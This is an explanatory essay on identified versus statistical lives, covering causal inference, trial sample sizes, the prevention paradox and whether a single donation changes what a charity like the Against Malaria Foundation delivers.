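# Identified and statistical lives: why the effect of a single donation or vaccination cannot be observed

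## Identified lives, statistical lives and what would have happened otherwise

Writers on public health, economics and ethics distinguish identified lives from statistical lives. An identified life is that of a particular person whom the decision-maker knows to be in danger. A standard example is Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Saving a statistical life means lowering risk across a group by enough to expect one fewer death, without anyone knowing who would have died. Vaccination campaigns, mosquito nets and road barriers save statistical lives.

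On 14 October 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure fell into an abandoned well in Midland and got stuck 22 feet below ground. Rescuers lowered a microphone, heard her voice and started drilling, and they brought her up alive 58 hours after her fall, as Waxman (2017) recounts in *Baby Jessica's Rescue from a Well Capped Off a Terrifying Week*. An enormous television audience followed the rescue, and strangers sent toys, cards and cash. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) open *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, an early paper on the subject, with her case and put the donations to her family at more than $700,000. Press accounts give higher figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An epilogue to '87 rescue saga* (2011) mentions a trust fund of up to $800,000, and Waxman repeats a magazine's figure of $1.2 million.

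These donations may have done McClure a lot of good after her rescue, but she would almost certainly have come out of the well alive without them. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, describe the money as sent "for the rescue effort", but Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) date the gifts to the months after she was out and add that nobody was counting the cost of the drilling. According to Deseret News' *Baby Jessica rescued from well after 58 hours* (2024), the fund at a local bank was for medical bills and counselling.

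Small and Loewenstein suggest that the same money, spent on preventive health care, might have saved hundreds of children. Saving even two hundred would require preventive care to avert one death for about every $3,500 spent. It might have done so, but nobody could have confirmed it by identifying the two hundred children it saved.

The American economist Thomas Schelling had described the same contrast in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", in a passage that Jenni and Loewenstein quote at the head of their paper. Schelling imagines a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and predicts that the post office will be swamped with small donations for her. He then imagines a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause "a barely perceptible increase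 in preventable deaths". He expects few people to shed a tear or donate in response.

Schelling invented this example and chose details that strengthen the case for the hospitals. The girl gains a few months at most, while the hospitals might lose any number of patients who would otherwise have lived for decades. The example has still lasted, because most readers recognise the reaction in themselves. Jenni and Loewenstein call the pattern the "identifiable victim effect", and later experiments on giving have tested how strong it is and what causes it.

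The patients who will die in those hospitals are also real people, and some are presumably six years old with brown hair. Their lives are called "statistical" because the decision-maker does not know which patients will die.

### Before, after, and without a face

When people discuss statistical lives, they often conflate three things: nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed, nobody knows afterwards whose life the help saved, and nobody has the victim's name or picture. People rarely distinguish them because all three are true of most public health programmes. But each can occur without the others, and they cause donors different kinds of trouble.

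Suppose a donor helps to buy a lifeboat. Nobody can say yet which sailor will need it. Two winters later, its crew pulls a fisherman out of freezing water, miles from any other vessel. He can be about as sure as anyone ever is that he would otherwise have drowned. His life was a statistical one when the donor gave, but after the rescue everybody knows whom the lifeboat saved.

Doctors can know every patient in danger by name and still not know whom they saved. Suppose a hundred patients on a hospital ward have an infection that kills thirty in a hundred without a certain drug and twenty in a hundred with it. The doctors give the drug to all of them, and eighty survive. If the drug harms nobody, about ten of those eighty are alive because of it and about seventy would have recovered anyway, but there may be no test that can distinguish the two groups.

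A life can be identified before anyone knows the person's name or face. If a mine collapses on one man and the people at the surface have not yet worked out who he is, a particular person will still die without help, though he isn't vivid to anyone. Jenni and Loewenstein treat this vividness, which comes from photographs, tearful parents and live coverage, as one of four possible causes of the identifiable victim effect, separate from whether the victims are already fixed. Charities can also supply a face when nobody knows whose life is at stake. A leaflet for a mosquito-net programme may carry a photograph of a real child who sleeps under one of the nets. That child would quite likely have survived without the net, so the photograph gives donors someone to care about without showing whom the nets saved.

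Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, point out that knowing beforehand who is in danger draws public attention and makes people feel they must rescue them, while knowing afterwards whom a decision killed or spared may be necessary to hold the decision-maker responsible. A donor to a vaccination campaign usually knows neither, and without the later knowledge the donor cannot check the result by looking at the people concerned.

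The line between identified and statistical lives is also less sharp than the two definitions suggest. Hammitt and Treich model each person as facing a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines how large the person's risk is and how much the policy would change it. The second determines whether the person dies. Before anyone knows the result of the first stage, everyone in the group appears to face the same risk, and the lives at stake are statistical. If the result becomes known and the risks differ widely, the lives are identified. Most real cases fall in between. For example, a health worker who weighs a thousand children and finds that fifty are badly malnourished knows which children are more likely to die, but not which ones will.

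### A thousand children

A small example can illustrate the three terms that recur in any estimate of lives saved. In a group of 1,000 children, each has a 1.0% risk of dying in the coming year. A programme lowers each child's risk to 0.9%.

The expected value of an uncertain result is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For one child without the programme there are two possibilities, one death or none, so the expected number of deaths is

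1 × 0.010 + 0 × 0.990 = 0.010.

Across 1,000 children, that makes 10 expected deaths without the programme and 9 with it. The difference, 1, is the estimated number of deaths averted, which is also what people mean by one statistical life saved. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) describe the same approach for pollution rules, which slightly reduce the probability of an early death but don't guarantee that any individual will avoid one. Government analysts add these small reductions together over everyone affected.

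The 10 deaths are the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. If the programme goes ahead, people can count the deaths that occur, but they can only estimate how many would have occurred without it. Last year's deaths are often a poor substitute for that estimate. If 13 children died last year and 9 died this year, the programme may have saved four, or the difference may be due to a measles outbreak last year and a good harvest this year. The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* says that analysts must compare the risk under a policy to conditions without it over the same defined period.

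Chance also makes the effect hard to observe. An expected value of 9 deaths is an average over many imaginary repetitions, and the number in any actual year may differ. If the children's deaths are independent of one another, there will still be 10 or more deaths in about four years out of ten, even if the programme works exactly as described. Somebody who looked only at the count in those years would conclude that nothing had changed.

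The number of children saved varies as well. Suppose the programme harms nobody, and each of the 1,000 children has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a child who would die without it and live with it. The probability that the group contains no such child is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The probability of exactly one is also about 37%, and the probability of two or more is about 26%. "One death averted" is therefore an expected value, and a charity could not honestly promise that it had saved one of these children.

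Chance matters much less in larger groups. Among a million children with the same risks, the expected deaths are 10,000 without the programme and 9,000 with it, and chance would usually move the actual count by no more than a couple of hundred. If the estimate of 10,000 is right, a gap of 1,000 is far too large to be luck, and it is good evidence of how many children the programme saved. But about 991,000 children survive, and no family can learn from the totals whether their child is one of the roughly 1,000 who would otherwise have died.

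Expected value by itself gives no extra weight to an identified person. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* illustrates this with a mine whose owners can pay either to rescue one trapped miner, who would then almost certainly live, or to make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of death by almost one percentage point. Both options save almost one life in expectation. Whether the trapped miner still has the stronger claim is a moral dispute that this calculation cannot settle.

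### What the "value of a statistical life" measures

The phrase "value of a statistical life", which sounds like a price put on a person, also goes back to Schelling's essay. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, explains that Schelling wanted to avoid the question of what a human life is worth. He asked instead what it is worth to lower the chance of death, and to whom, and answered that the people who may die should be the judges. People already make such choices when they buy a smoke detector or take a dangerous job for higher pay.

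The "value of a statistical life" measures willingness to pay for small reductions in the risk of death. In an example from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death. The agency stresses that this figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, although the phrase misleadingly suggests a price on a person.

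The value of a statistical life also differs from the cost of averting a death, which is what donors usually want to know. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. Officials use that figure to help decide whether a safer road is worth building, but it doesn't show how much a charity has to spend to prevent a child's death from malaria.

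### The donor's question

The people who sent money to Midland had seen the child they were helping and knew that she had lived, but their gifts had very little to do with her survival. Someone who gives to the programme for the thousand children may have made much more difference, but will never meet anyone who can confirm it.

That donor is missing two comparisons. One is between the children with the programme and the same children without it. The other is between the programme with the gift and the programme without it, since another funder might have paid, or the charity might have carried on regardless. A donor could be right about how the programme affected the children but wrong about whether the gift made a difference to the programme. It remains unclear what donors can reasonably believe about the effect of their gifts if nobody can see the people those gifts saved.

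## Why nobody can tell whom a vaccine or a net saved

The donor at the end of the last section is missing two comparisons. One is between children with a programme and the same children without it, a kind of comparison statisticians have worked on since the 1920s. In 1923 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman wanted to compare varieties of a crop by sowing them on different plots of one field. He supposed that every plot had a yield for each variety, including those that nobody sowed there. In the English translation, Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, these numbers are "unknown potential yields". He pictured an urn for each variety, holding one ball for each plot with the yield written on it. Once a plot's ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for that plot disappear from all the others. A farmer who sows one variety on a plot therefore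 cannot learn what another would have yielded there that summer.

In 1974 the American statistician Donald Rubin based his definition of a causal effect on the same idea, without knowing of Neyman's version. He also applied it to studies in which nobody assigns the treatment at random. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin recalls Neyman saying he didn't really believe in statistical inference about causes outside randomised experiments.

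Statisticians call the two results a person could have, one with a treatment and one without it, potential outcomes. Only one of them ever occurs. Let Y₁ be a child's result after a year with a mosquito net and Y₀ her result after the same year without it, with 1 for alive and 0 for dead. The effect of the net on this child is Y₁ − Y₀, which equals 1 if the net saves her, 0 if it makes no difference to whether she lives, and −1 in the unlikely case that it kills her.

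Nobody can observe what happens to the same child both with and without a vaccine or net, so nobody can observe the difference it makes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". He stressed the word "observe" because people can often be confident about an effect they haven't observed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on can reasonably think the room would otherwise have stayed dark, since it was dark a moment ago and nothing else has changed. They could not be as confident if the light had been flickering all evening.

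Scientists can get round the problem when they can assume that a thing behaves the same from one minute to the next, or that two things are alike in every respect that matters. Neither assumption is much use for a child and a net. She can't live the same year twice, with and without the net, and even twins who share a bed don't get the same mosquito bites. Holland's alternative is to estimate the average effect over a population, rather than the effect on each person, by treating some people and comparing them with others who aren't treated.

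He warns that the average may be irrelevant to a particular person if effects differ widely between people, as they always do when the outcome is death. A programme that lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points saves an average of 0.0025 lives per child, but the actual effect is 0 for nearly all children and 1 for a few.

### Four types of children

When the only results are life and death, there are just four combinations of potential outcomes. The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins described four such types in 1986 for people exposed to a cause of disease, as *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* recounts. Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, applies the same scheme to patients who may survive or die. For nets it looks like this:

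| | Would live without a net | Would die without a net |
|---|---|---|
| **Would live with a net** | Survives either way | Saved |
| **Would die with a net** | Harmed | Dies either way |

If a health worker gives a family a net and finds their daughter alive a year later, the health worker knows that the girl belongs in the top row. Whether the net saved her depends on the column, which the health worker can't know because it depends on what would have happened without the net. Likewise, nobody can tell whether a girl who died without a net would have survived with one.

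A medical examination won't help much either. A net that works leaves no trace in the child, because the infectious bite never happened. A blood test can show that a child has antibodies from a vaccine, but not whether she would otherwise have caught the virus, let alone been among the minority who die of it.

### The chance that a survivor was saved

Nobody can tell which survivors the treatment saved, but the death rates with and without it give the chance that it saved any one of them, provided that it harms nobody. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities based on how much good it estimates they do per dollar, gives an example in *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024). In its simplified model of a programme that gives young children preventive malaria medicine, the yearly risk of death from malaria is 0.5% without the medicine and 0.25% with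 it.

Among 400 such children, two would die on average without the medicine and one would die with it. So 398 survive either way, one dies either way and one is saved. At the end of the year, 399 children are alive, and the medicine saved one of them.

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let p₀ be the risk of death without the treatment and p₁ the risk with it. If the treatment harms nobody, everyone who dies with it would also have died without it, so a share p₁ of the group dies either way. The share who would die without it, p₀, consists of those children plus the saved ones, which makes the saved share p₀ − p₁. All the saved children are among the survivors, who make up 1 − p₁ of the group. The chance that a surviving, treated child was saved is therefore

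(p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁) = 0.0025 / 0.9975 ≈ 1 in 399.

Doctors use a closely related figure, the "number needed to treat", which is how many people must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. It is 1 / (p₀ − p₁), or 400 here. The two figures are nearly equal here because almost everybody survives, but they differ more when the disease is more dangerous. On the hospital ward in the previous section, where the drug cut deaths from 30 in 100 to 20, the number needed to treat is 10, but a treated patient who survives has a 1 in 8 chance of owing their survival to the drug.

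GiveWell's researchers would have liked to follow the saved children to learn whether the medicine saves the same ones each year. But they call these children "unobservable", so they look instead at children recently discharged from hospital after severe malaria, many of whom would probably have died without treatment.

The same formula shows why surgeons often know whom they have saved. Suppose that 99 in 100 patients with a burst artery die without an operation and 40 in 100 die with it. Of every 100 patients who have the operation, 60 survive, and only one would have lived without it. So the surgeon saved at least 59 of the 60. Although the operation is far more dangerous than a mosquito net and fails far more often, each survivor can be about 98% sure that it worked. Jessica McClure's rescuers could also know that they had saved her, because a toddler stuck 22 feet down a well would not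 have got out by herself.

Even the surgeon hasn't observed what would have happened without the operation. The surgeon is confident that it saved the patient because earlier patients died without it, and assumes this patient was like those patients. That assumption is easy to accept when nearly everyone dies untreated. By contrast, 199 in 200 children without nets would survive malaria that year.

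### If a treatment can also kill

The calculation for the 400 children assumed that the medicine killed none of them, which the death rates cannot confirm. Peña shows that the average effect on survival equals the share of people the treatment saves minus the share it harms, and a trial measures only this difference.

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save one patient in ten and kill another one in ten. The trial results would be the same in both cases, although most patients would want to know which was true before taking the drug.

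Neyman had met this difficulty in crop trials. He could not directly calculate the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot, because he only ever saw one of them, so he advised assuming a perfect positive correlation. Holland recounts a related argument that Neyman had in 1935 with the British statistician R. A. Fisher. Fisher wanted to test whether a treatment made no difference to any plot, while Neyman wanted to test whether it made no difference on average. Neyman thought that if the averages were equal, the effects on single plots were "uninteresting and academic". That view is reasonable for a farmer who sells the whole harvest, but much less so for a patient, who is concerned with the treatment's effect on one person.

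*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) calls it a common misunderstanding that a randomised trial reveals the share of people who benefit. Without strong, untestable assumptions, a trial only sets limits on that share. In another invented example from Mueller and Pearl, 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it. The drug must save at least the difference, 28% of patients, and at most the 49% who survive with it. If a patient takes the drug and survives, the chance that the drug saved her could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 100%.

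Mueller and Pearl show that a survey of people who choose for themselves can sometimes narrow this range. In their example, 19% of all women take the drug and live, and 9% avoid it and die. Only these women could be ones the drug would save, because a woman it would save lives if she takes it and dies if she doesn't. So the drug saves at most 28% of women. The trial had already shown that it saves at least 28%, so it saves 28% and harms none. The men have the same results in the trial and choose the drug just as often, but 70% of the men who choose it survive, compared with 27% of the women who do. Among men, the drug saves 49% and kills 21%.

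This method is ingenious, but it assumes that people respond to the drug in the same way inside and outside a trial, and Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on that assumption. It also works only if people's choices are related to how the drug would affect them. Parents who hang up a net can hardly tell which of their children it will make a difference to, so surveying them would probably add little. And the method gives the share of people who benefit without identifying them.

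Whether or not the malaria medicine killed any children, the chance that it saved a given survivor is between 1 in 399 and 2 in 399. Only two of the 400 children would have died without it, so it saved at most two. If it saved both and killed one other child, the death rates would be the same as if it had saved one and killed none.

A deeper objection to the table is that a child may not have a fixed fate. Whether she dies without a net may depend on which mosquito comes through the window. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) gives each person a probability of each outcome instead of a fixed type. On that view, almost everyone has some chance of "harm" from even a very good treatment, in the sense that she might be unlucky with it when she would have been lucky without it. If all 400 children have the same risks and their luck with the medicine is independent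 of their luck without it, a child's survival is no evidence of how she would have fared without it. The chance that she would have died is then the original 0.5%, or 1 in 200. That is about double the earlier answer, but no parent could tell the difference.

### Counting deaths in a village

A donor might accept all this and ask for something simpler, such as a count of the deaths in a village that received nets. Suppose two villages have the same number of young children, living in the same conditions, and only one gets nets. We would expect 8 child deaths a year in the village without nets and 7 in the village with them.

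When deaths are rare and independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, is the square root of the expected count. For the difference between the two villages, it is the square root of 8 + 7, or about 3.9 deaths, while the nets prevent one. The village with nets therefore records more deaths than the other in about 35% of such comparisons, the same number in about 10%, and fewer in only about 55%.

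So a donor who visited both villages and trusted the count would often conclude that the nets were killing children. Real villages also differ in other ways. One may be nearer to a swamp or further from a clinic, which could easily obscure a difference of one death.

Comparing more villages makes the effect much easier to detect. With a hundred villages on each side, the expected number of deaths is 800 without nets and 700 with them, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 39. If the two groups were otherwise the same, the villages with nets would have more deaths in roughly one comparison in 200.

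Researchers who plan a trial turn this reasoning around and ask how many children they need. They usually want no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference they expect if it is real. The second figure is the trial's "power". For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of children in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

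The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square brackets contain the chance variation for one child from each group, and the denominator is the square of the effect the researchers hope to find.

For the programme in the previous section, which cut each child's risk from 1.0% to 0.9%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0089) / 0.001² ≈ 148,000.

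The trial would need nearly 300,000 children in all. About 1,480 would die in the group without the programme and about 1,330 in the group with it, a gap of 148 deaths. Chance alone would typically move that gap by about 53 deaths in either direction, and the gap has to be 2.8 times as large as this chance variation to meet both requirements.

Because the effect is squared in the calculation, a trial needs many more children to detect a smaller effect. If the programme cut the risk only to 0.95%, half as large a reduction, each group would need about 606,000 children. If it cut a risk of 0.5% in half, as GiveWell assumes for deaths from malaria, about 9,400 per group would be enough. A charity can therefore do a lot of good by slightly reducing the risk for very many people, yet have no realistic prospect of proving it with its own trial.

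These figures assume that researchers assign each child separately. They often have to assign whole villages, either for practical reasons or because one family's nets may protect the neighbours. Children in the same village share a water supply, a clinic and an outbreak of measles, so a second child from the same village adds less information than a child from another. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of children per village and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 200 children per village and a ρ of only 0.002, the required sample rises from 148,000 to about 207,000.

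### Saved by somebody else's vaccination

When a disease is infectious, a vaccine or net can also save a child who didn't receive it. Suppose a six-year-old is vaccinated against measles and therefore doesn't bring it home to her baby brother, who is too young for the vaccine. She would probably have recovered from measles, but he might have died of it. If so, the vaccination saved a child who doesn't appear in the clinic's records.

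The table of four types doesn't work here, because it assumed that a child's fate depends only on whether she herself is treated. The baby's fate depends on whether his sister, the children she sits next to at school, and their brothers and sisters are vaccinated. If ten children could each be vaccinated or not, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of vaccination, and in principle the baby has a potential outcome for each, though only one pattern will occur.

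Sometimes a child survives only because several other people were vaccinated. Suppose a boy had two sisters, either of whom would have infected him if she had caught measles. Vaccinating only one sister would have left him in danger from the other. Vaccinating both saved his life, but it makes little sense to ask which injection did it.

Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children in the same place can also understate a vaccine's benefit, because unvaccinated children are safer when fewer of their playmates are infected. Suppose that the risk of death was 1.0% before a campaign, and that afterwards it is 0.5% for vaccinated children and 0.7% for the rest. The two groups differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but the campaign lowered the risk by 0.5 points for the vaccinated children and by 0.3 points for the others. Insecticide-treated nets can have a similar effect, since a mosquito that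 dies on one family's net will not bite the family next door. To measure the whole benefit, researchers have to compare places that had the campaign with places that did not.

### The prevention paradox

In the 1980s the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the "prevention paradox", in which a measure that brings large benefits to a population offers little to each person who takes part. He drew attention to how this affects people's motivation. For 399 of the 400 families who gave their child malaria medicine, it made no difference to the child's survival. It saved the remaining family's child, but that family doesn't know this, so it has no more reason to be grateful than the others.

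*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that people may find it unrewarding to change their habits so that a few cases don't occur, and that public support may be weak for the same reason. Rose thought doctors have this problem too. Patients thank their surgeon, but when prevention works, the illness doesn't occur and nobody comes back to thank the doctor. It is easier to stay enthusiastic about finding and treating the people at highest risk, because they have a visible problem.

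Other writers use "prevention paradox" for a related fact, that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more of the total harm than heavy drinkers do. This helps to explain why the benefits per person are so small, since preventing most of the deaths means reaching a great many people who would not have died of the disease anyway.

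Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes the puzzle of a policy that can be "brilliant for the population" but only marginally useful to any individual, and asks what an individual's risk really measures. Answering that question partly resolves the puzzle. If each child's fate is fixed, her own risk of dying this year was always either 0 or 1, and "0.5%" describes how little anyone knew about her. In that case, the medicine gave one child decades of life rather than giving 400 children a tiny benefit each. The benefit looks marginal to every family only because no family can tell beforehand whether its child is the one who will be saved.

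Rose also worried about side effects, because even a rare one can outweigh a small benefit per person. If a medicine saves one child in 400, a complication that kills one in 400 cancels the benefit. A nurse who treated a few hundred children could easily see no such death, or see one and attribute it to another cause.

A vaccine's success can make its benefit even harder to see. Britain began offering free diphtheria vaccination to children across the country in 1940. According to *Vaccinating Britain* (2019), diphtheria deaths fell from 2,480 that year to 49 in 1950. A fall that large can't be luck, and many of the people the vaccine saved are probably still alive, in their late seventies and eighties, with no way of knowing that it saved them. But medical authorities worried that parents who no longer saw diphtheria would stop bothering with the vaccine, and in 1950 the number of children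 receiving it suddenly dropped.

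## Whether one donation changes what a charity delivers

Even if mosquito nets save lives, a particular gift may not lead to any more nets. Another funder might have paid for the same nets, or the gift might be too small to change the charity's order. Nobody can observe the charity's purchases both with and without the gift, because it spends each year's budget only once, just as nobody can observe the same child both with and without a net.

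### From a gift to an order

Suppose a donor gives $60 to the Top Charities Fund, a pool of money that GiveWell divides among charities it recommends. The money stays in the fund with other donations until GiveWell chooses a programme, and a charity may then order nets by the million. GiveWell (2021) estimates that it costs about $6 to deliver a net to a household, so the donor may picture ten nets, but nobody buys ten nets with that particular $60.

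In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) for nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, about $57.9 million came from the Top Charities Fund, $212.2 million from Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, and $5.8 million from rolled-over funds. A $60 gift is about one part in 4.6 million of that grant, and very probably no one in Congo would notice if it were missing.

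### A small chance of a large order

A gift that will probably change nothing can still have a worthwhile expected effect. Suppose a factory sells $6 nets only in lots of 1,000, so a lot costs $6,000. A charity buys as many lots as it can afford when its appeal closes. If other people have given $45,000, it buys seven lots with or without a donor's $60. If they have given $47,950, the $60 takes the total past $48,000 and the charity buys eight lots instead of seven.

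So the gift matters only if the other donations leave the charity within $60 of the next lot. If every amount of leftover money between zero and $6,000 is equally likely, the chance of this is 60/6,000, or 1%. The expected number of extra nets is

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10.

The expected number of nets does not depend on the size of the lot. If the factory sold nets in lots of 100,000, the gift would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an extra lot, but that lot would be a hundred times as large, so the expected number would still be 10. GiveWell estimates that saving a life with nets costs about $5,500, so a lot of 1,000 nets should save about one child on average. The donor has a 1% chance of adding that lot and otherwise adds nothing.

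A charity that carries leftover money into its next appeal doesn't waste it, but the calculation stays much the same. By any given date, there is about a 1% chance that the charity has bought one more lot than it would have without the gift.

This argument comes from a debate about eating meat. In *Do I Make a Difference* (2011), the philosopher Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken on a factory farm. Kagan doesn't claim to know the real number, but he argues that if it is T, the customer has roughly a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens. Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross had made similar arguments in 1980 and 2004. Singer thought that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds was as good a reason to become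 a vegetarian as the certainty of saving ten.

Kagan also points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the final total, not on the order of purchases, and the same is true of donations. The gift that takes a charity's total past $6,000 makes no difference if someone else gives $60 an hour later, because the charity would have reached $6,000 anyway. If exactly 100 people give $60 each, the charity can just afford one lot, and it would have bought none if any one of them had not given. With 101 donors, the charity still buys one lot, but it would have done so without any one of their gifts.

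### Buffers and known budgets

The 1% figure assumes that the donor has no idea how much money the charity will have left over. Kagan admits that his argument fails for people who know the numbers. If a customer knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, the customer would also know that a 67th purchase could not trigger an order, so its expected effect on chickens would be zero.

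Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough to be in roughly this position. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would add 5,000 shirts. But anyone who knows his sales history would put the chance that a given purchase is that sale far below 1 in 5,000.

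Budolfson thinks that meat supply chains contain similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food, which absorb the effect of one customer's choice. Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, doubts that a farm would respond even to a difference of a whole crate. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) quotes her suggestion that farms probably produce as much as their space and resources allow. If one butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another client.

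Charities can have buffers too. A charity might hold a large reserve and order only as many nets as a government has agreed to distribute. A small gift would then go into the reserve and might stay there for years. A gift can also be more valuable if the donor knows how close the charity is to buying another lot. If the charity announces on the last day of its appeal that it is $50 short of another lot, a $60 gift will almost certainly add 1,000 nets.

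But the 1% would be badly wrong only if the donor could predict the charity's income very precisely. Suppose the donor's best guess is that everyone else's gifts will leave the charity halfway between two lots, $3,000 short of the next one, and that the error in this guess is normally distributed. If the standard deviation is $1,000, the chance that $60 triggers a lot is only about 0.05%, and the expected effect is half a net. If it is $3,000, the chance is 0.99%, and the expected effect is almost ten nets. Hardly anyone could predict the income of a charity that raises tens of millions of dollars to within $3,000.

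Isaacs and colleagues make this argument about chickens. They concede to Budolfson that the chance of triggering an order for n chickens need not be 1 in n, but they think shoppers know too little about total sales for buffers to matter much. They use an economic estimate that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens. From this, they calculate that a single purchase adds at least 0.68 chickens in expectation, even for a shopper who could predict a year's American consumption, about 9.6 billion birds, to within 20 million.

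McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, add that shoppers can't tell from the existence of waste how close they are to a threshold. A supermarket may throw away the same amount of chicken every week however much it sells, and still order more when it sells more. Likewise, a charity that always keeps $1 million in reserve will spend further gifts on nets once the reserve is full.

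These replies seem to me to handle lots and buffers fairly well, but they rest on the premise that large changes in demand change production. The equivalent premise for a charity is that it would deliver many more nets if it received much more money, which is sometimes false. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that the best arguments against one person acting are usually just as good against many people acting together. If a charity has no use for another $10 million, a thousand donors who give $60 each will achieve no more than one of them would alone.

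Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, apply this worry to donations. They express the good that an extra dollar does as a product of three factors:

(change in good ÷ change in activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in budget) × (change in budget ÷ change in donations).

A donation's effect is the product of several factors, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Researchers might have excellent evidence that nets save children and that the charity distributes them cheaply, while the last factor, how much the donation changes what the charity delivers, is a "hidden zero". For example, if a large funder had promised to bring the charity's budget up to $50 million, a $60 donation from the public would reduce the funder's contribution by $60, and the charity would buy no additional nets.

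### Money that moves elsewhere

The large funder in that example still has the $60 and will presumably spend it on something else. The $60 is displaced funding, which is money that other funders would have spent on a programme but move elsewhere because a donor has paid. GiveWell calls this "funging", from "fungibility". The donor's gift may do no good at the charity that received it, but some good wherever the displaced money goes.

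GiveWell gives an example in which it has $15 million to allocate. Its best opportunity is a vitamin A programme run by Helen Keller Intl that needs $5 million, and its next best is a net programme that needs $20 million. If a donor sends $50 to the vitamin programme, GiveWell needs to give it $50 less and can spend that money on nets, so the donor's gift leads to more nets. For this reason GiveWell publishes the estimated effects of its grants rather than those of individual donations.

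The same reasoning shows why a charity's average results can mislead donors. In another of GiveWell's examples, AMF can spend $1 million in the areas of Nigeria with the most malaria, where it would save a life for every $5,000, and a further $2 million in areas with less malaria, at $8,000 per life. The average across both is about $6,700. But if AMF will raise more than $1 million anyway, losing any one gift would mean fewer nets in the areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. As with Kagan's chickens, this is true of every gift, regardless of who gave first.

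Some critics think that small donors have almost no effect because their gifts displace money that large funders would otherwise give. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that the top charities can use only a limited amount of money and that large funders have far more than that. If so, the charities would probably get what they need even if individuals gave less.

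The Congo grant is evidence against this, at least for nets. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money. GiveWell expects that without its grant, about 16 of Congo's 26 provinces would have had no mass distribution of nets between 2027 and 2029. That estimate draws on figures from AMF, which stood to receive the money, so there is some reason for caution. But the cap is a published rule, and it very likely leaves a funding gap in a country with about 11% of the world's malaria deaths.

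### Why 92 million nets became 46 million

The grant described in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) will pay for about 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks only 46 million of them are additional, meaning that nobody would have distributed them without the grant. GiveWell attributes most of the difference to the cost of delivery. It expects the Global Fund to spend about $115 million on delivery alone, money the Global Fund would otherwise have spent on both buying and delivering nets.

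A simplified example shows how this halves the number. Suppose each net costs $2 to buy and $2 to deliver. A public funder with $120 million could buy and deliver 30 million nets by itself. If a donor buys 60 million nets for $120 million, the public funder spends all its money delivering them. The donor has paid for 60 million nets, but 30 million would have reached households anyway. The donor has spent $4 for each additional net, the full cost of buying and delivering one.

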